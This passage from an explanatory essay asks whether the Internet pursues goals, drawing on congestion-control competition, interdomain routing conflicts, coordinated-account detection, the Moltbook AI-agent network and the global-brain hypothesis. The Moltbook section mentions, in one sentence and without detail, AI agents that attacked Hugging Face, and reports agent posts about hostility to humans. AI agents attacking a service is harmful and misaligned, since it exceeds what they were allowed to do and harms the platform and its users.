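The result about total utility also assumes that all senders respond to the same kind of congestion signal. *Evaluation of TCP Congestion Control for Public High-Performance Wide-Area Networks* (2026) calls CUBIC, which responds to losses, the dominant algorithm on today's Internet, and reports that Google uses the third version of BBR for its search site and YouTube. *BBR's Sharing Behavior with CUBIC and Reno* (Sarpkaya, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that BBR accounts for about 40 per cent of traffic by volume.

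In *Network Equilibrium of Heterogeneous Congestion Control Protocols* (2005), Tang, Wang and colleagues studied networks where some senders respond to losses and others to delays. Each link then has two prices, one for each group, so no single number can play the role that the price of 1.5 played above. They proved that an equilibrium, meaning a stable set of prices and rates, still exists under mild assumptions. But in general it no longer maximises total utility, and there may be several equilibria.

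One example from Tang and colleagues has three flows and three links. In one equilibrium the two outer links are full and the middle one is not, but the same senders and capacities also allow an equilibrium in which a different set of links is full. Another example has infinitely many equilibria, though almost all networks have a finite, odd number. They also produced multiple equilibria in experiments with real algorithms on a test network.

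This undermines the method in the table, because an investigator who measured the rates twice without changing anything could get two different answers. A 2010 follow-up, *Equilibrium of Heterogeneous Congestion Control*, adds that the shares can depend on router settings and the order in which flows arrive. Tang and Andrew, in *Game Theory for Heterogeneous Flow Control*, therefore replace the single optimisation with a game among several. In the terms used for the fish market, this explanation relies less on a goal of the group and more on the members' separate goals.

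The first version of BBR departs even further from the theory. It limits the data it has in transit according to its estimates of the path's speed and delay, and this cap doesn't depend on how many other flows are present. A model by Ware and colleagues, which Sarpkaya and colleagues tested, predicts the share left for the loss-based flows as:

share = 1/2 − 1/(2X) − 4N/q

Here N is the number of BBR flows, q is the number of packets that fit in the queue, and X is the size of the queue relative to what the path itself can hold. With one BBR flow, a queue of 1,000 packets and X = 8, the other flows together get 0.5 − 0.0625 − 0.004 = 0.43 of the capacity. The BBR flow gets most of the remaining 57 per cent, but loses a little during the time it spends checking the delay. The formula gives the same result whether the BBR flow has one rival or fifty, so this split cannot result from a fairness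 goal of the kind in the table. The model matched Sarpkaya and colleagues' measurements well, especially against a single rival, but neither it nor the other model they tested describes the third version of BBR properly.

BBR and CUBIC may also never settle. Scherrer, Perrig and Schmid (2025), in *A Control-Theoretic Perspective on BBR/CUBIC Congestion-Control Competition*, trace this to a measurement error. About every ten seconds, a BBR sender nearly stops for a fifth of a second to let the queue empty and measure the path's delay without it. CUBIC keeps sending, and if it is sending a lot at that moment, the queue stays partly full and BBR overestimates the delay, in one experiment by 34 per cent. BBR then keeps too much data in transit, which forces CUBIC to slow down. By a later check, CUBIC is sending so little that the queue does empty. BBR then measures the delay correctly and reduces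 its rate, and CUBIC recovers until the cycle starts again.

In their tests with ten flows, the BBR flows always got more than their share, and the imbalance was worst when they were in the minority. Scherrer and colleagues conclude that real networks often meet the conditions for these swings. Later versions of BBR reduce the swings but are somewhat less fair or less responsive.

The claim that the Internet's senders maximise one total utility described the network well when they used one family of algorithms, but it describes today's mixture poorly. A weaker claim, that the senders jointly keep busy links well used and avoid another collapse like the one in 1986, probably still holds. But every sender has its own reason to want that, and we can infer almost nothing from the claim about how they would divide a link.

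### Routing between rival networks

Congestion control affects how fast data travels, and routing determines its path. The Internet consists of tens of thousands of networks run by telephone companies, universities, governments and others. The networks use a system called the Border Gateway Protocol to announce to their neighbours which destinations they can reach, and each operator ranks the available routes by its own policy. A company may prefer a longer route because it is cheaper or avoids a competitor.

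*The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing* (Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong, 2002) showed that such policies can conflict in ways that leave no stable outcome. This can happen with only three networks. Networks A, B and C can each reach a destination directly, but A prefers to go through B, B through C, and C through A. Each will use its preferred neighbour only if that neighbour goes direct.

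Suppose A goes direct. C then goes through A, so B can't go through C and has to go direct. That opens A's preferred route, through B, so A switches to it. Now suppose A starts by going through B. B must then be going direct, which it does only when C doesn't. C must therefore be going through A, but that works only if A goes direct, and here it doesn't. In every arrangement, some network would switch routes, so the routes can keep shifting for as long as the policies stay in force.

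Each network in the ring has a clear goal, but the ring as a whole has no utility function over routes. This failure differs from the one with BBR and CUBIC, where an equilibrium may exist but the senders circle around it. Other sets of policies have two stable outcomes. Which one the networks reach depends on who announces a route first, but an observer could easily mistake the outcome for a preference.

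Real routing is much more stable than the ring. Gao and Rexford showed in 2001 that routes will settle if networks prefer routes through their paying customers and follow some other ordinary business rules. The stability then comes from contracts that align the companies' separate interests. When a cable breaks, the networks usually find another path for the traffic, which fits the first aim on Clark's list. But each network would do this to keep its own customers connected.

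### Accounts that act together

People who attribute goals to "the Internet" often mean the accounts on it, as when a newspaper reports that the Internet has turned against a film. Researchers who look for organised campaigns start with traces that independent users would rarely have in common. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2021) describes a general method for doing this. Researchers choose a type of trace, such as identical images, the same sequence of hashtags, or reposts made at nearly the same moment. They then link accounts that share many of these traces, giving less weight to popular material, and examine the most strongly linked clusters.

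Comparing the number of links two accounts have in common with the number expected by chance can rule out coincidence, but not a common cause. If 10,000 links circulate in a week and two accounts each share 20 of them at random, they should have 20 × 20 ÷ 10,000 = 0.04 links in common, so an overlap of eight would not be a coincidence. But if both accounts belong to readers of one small newspaper that published 50 articles that week, and each reader shared 20 of those at random, the expected overlap is 20 × 20 ÷ 50 = 8, even if the two readers had no contact.

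Timing helps identify coordination, since two independent readers are unlikely to post within seconds of each other every time. But it doesn't establish the purpose of the posts. A government agency, a fan club promoting a new song, an emergency service and a firm that sells fake followers can all produce the same bursts of identical messages. With the agency or the firm, the group's apparent goal may belong to one person with a few hundred accounts. The fans might be working together, though some might only be pressing a button in an app that posts for them.

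When a platform suspends some of the accounts promoting a slogan, the rest may switch to a different slogan, or new accounts may replace the lost ones. In either case, someone is probably pursuing an outcome, though it could be a group or a single operator. To find out which, investigators usually need evidence from outside the posts, such as payments, shared login details or leaked instructions.

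### Moltbook

In January 2026, a social network for AI agents called Moltbook opened. People could read it, but only agents were supposed to post. Within days, posts about founding a religion and about hostility to humans had spread widely outside the site, and some readers took them as signs that the agents were forming a society with its own goals.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tested whether people were directing the posts by looking at when each account was active. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, software that wakes an agent at regular intervals to check the site. An agent left to itself should therefore post fairly regularly, and an owner who tells it what to write will make the timing less regular. The study measured this by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average. Four gaps of four hours give 0, while gaps of one, one, one and thirteen hours,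 which have the same average, give 1.3.

None of the six viral episodes the study traced began with a clearly autonomous agent. Three started with accounts whose irregular timing suggested human involvement, one showed a mixed pattern, and two came from accounts with too few posts to classify. Four accounts produced about a third of all comments, often seconds apart, which looks more like one operator's work than a conversation.

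The timing of posts doesn't reliably show who chose their content. A person can write an agent's instructions once and let it post on schedule for weeks, so an account that posts regularly may still be carrying out its owner's wishes. An agent that runs whenever it gets a reply would post irregularly even without human involvement. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt the most famous episodes, but it doesn't show how much of the ordinary activity people had asked for.

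Shortly before the site opened, *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) stated that no existing software agents set their own goals without some overall goal from their developers. Even if that is right, it leaves open the question about the group, because agents with assigned goals could still produce emergent behaviour. The paper defines this as behaviour of a whole system that arises from the interaction of its parts and can't be deduced from the parts alone.

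*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) bears more directly on whether the agents formed one system. It found that the average content on Moltbook soon became stable, but individual agents hardly changed in response to those they interacted with, and no agent kept its influence for long. The stable average could reflect similar models with similar instructions rather than a developing culture. If so, Moltbook was less of a group than the agents that attacked Hugging Face six months later. Those agents had a common problem and a board on which to solve it, while most Moltbook agents apparently had only an instruction to take part.

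### The global brain

Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist in Brussels, makes the boldest claim about the Internet's goals. In *The Global Superorganism* (2007), he argues that human society is coming to resemble a single organism, with computer networks and their users as its nervous system. He and others call this nervous system the global brain.

Part of the argument is about learning. In the 1990s Heylighen and Johan Bollen built a web of 150 common English nouns. Visitors moved from each word to the one they thought most closely related, and the links they used grew stronger and became easier to find. The web gradually came to reflect how people associate words, although no visitor had designed it. Heylighen compared this with how connections in a brain strengthen with use, and thought the whole World Wide Web could learn in a similar way.

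The experiment shows that a network can store something that no single user put there. It is weaker evidence of a goal, because the experimenters chose the rule for strengthening links and asked the visitors to look for related words. The experimenters and visitors already had the aim that one might attribute to the web. The same caution applies to a search engine that learns from clicks, because the company that owns it has aims that one can investigate separately.

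Engel and Malone found that integration rose in samples of Internet traffic, but their measure responds to timing and can't detect a goal, so the finding gives Heylighen little support. Other evidence weighs against attributing one goal to the whole Internet. Senders with different algorithms need not maximise any common total, neighbouring networks can have policies that no set of routes satisfies, and the agents on Moltbook barely influenced each other. A brain also contains conflicting processes, so none of this refutes the comparison between the Internet and a brain. It does mean that we can infer little from coordination in one layer about the layers above and below it.

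A larger problem is that supporters of the global brain seldom name an outcome precisely enough to test. "Solving humanity's problems" is too vague, like "the sellers want to do well", because almost any useful website fits it. A more specific claim would be that the web, its search engines and its users jointly direct people towards accurate answers. Researchers could test this on a small copy of the web by making a false answer more entertaining than the true one, so that it attracted more clicks. If the links and rankings shifted towards the false answer and stayed there, the system had been promoting whatever attracted attention, and had favoured accurate answers only because they did so. If users and sites began to correct the error by new means, even where sites lost visitors as a result, the claim would have some support.
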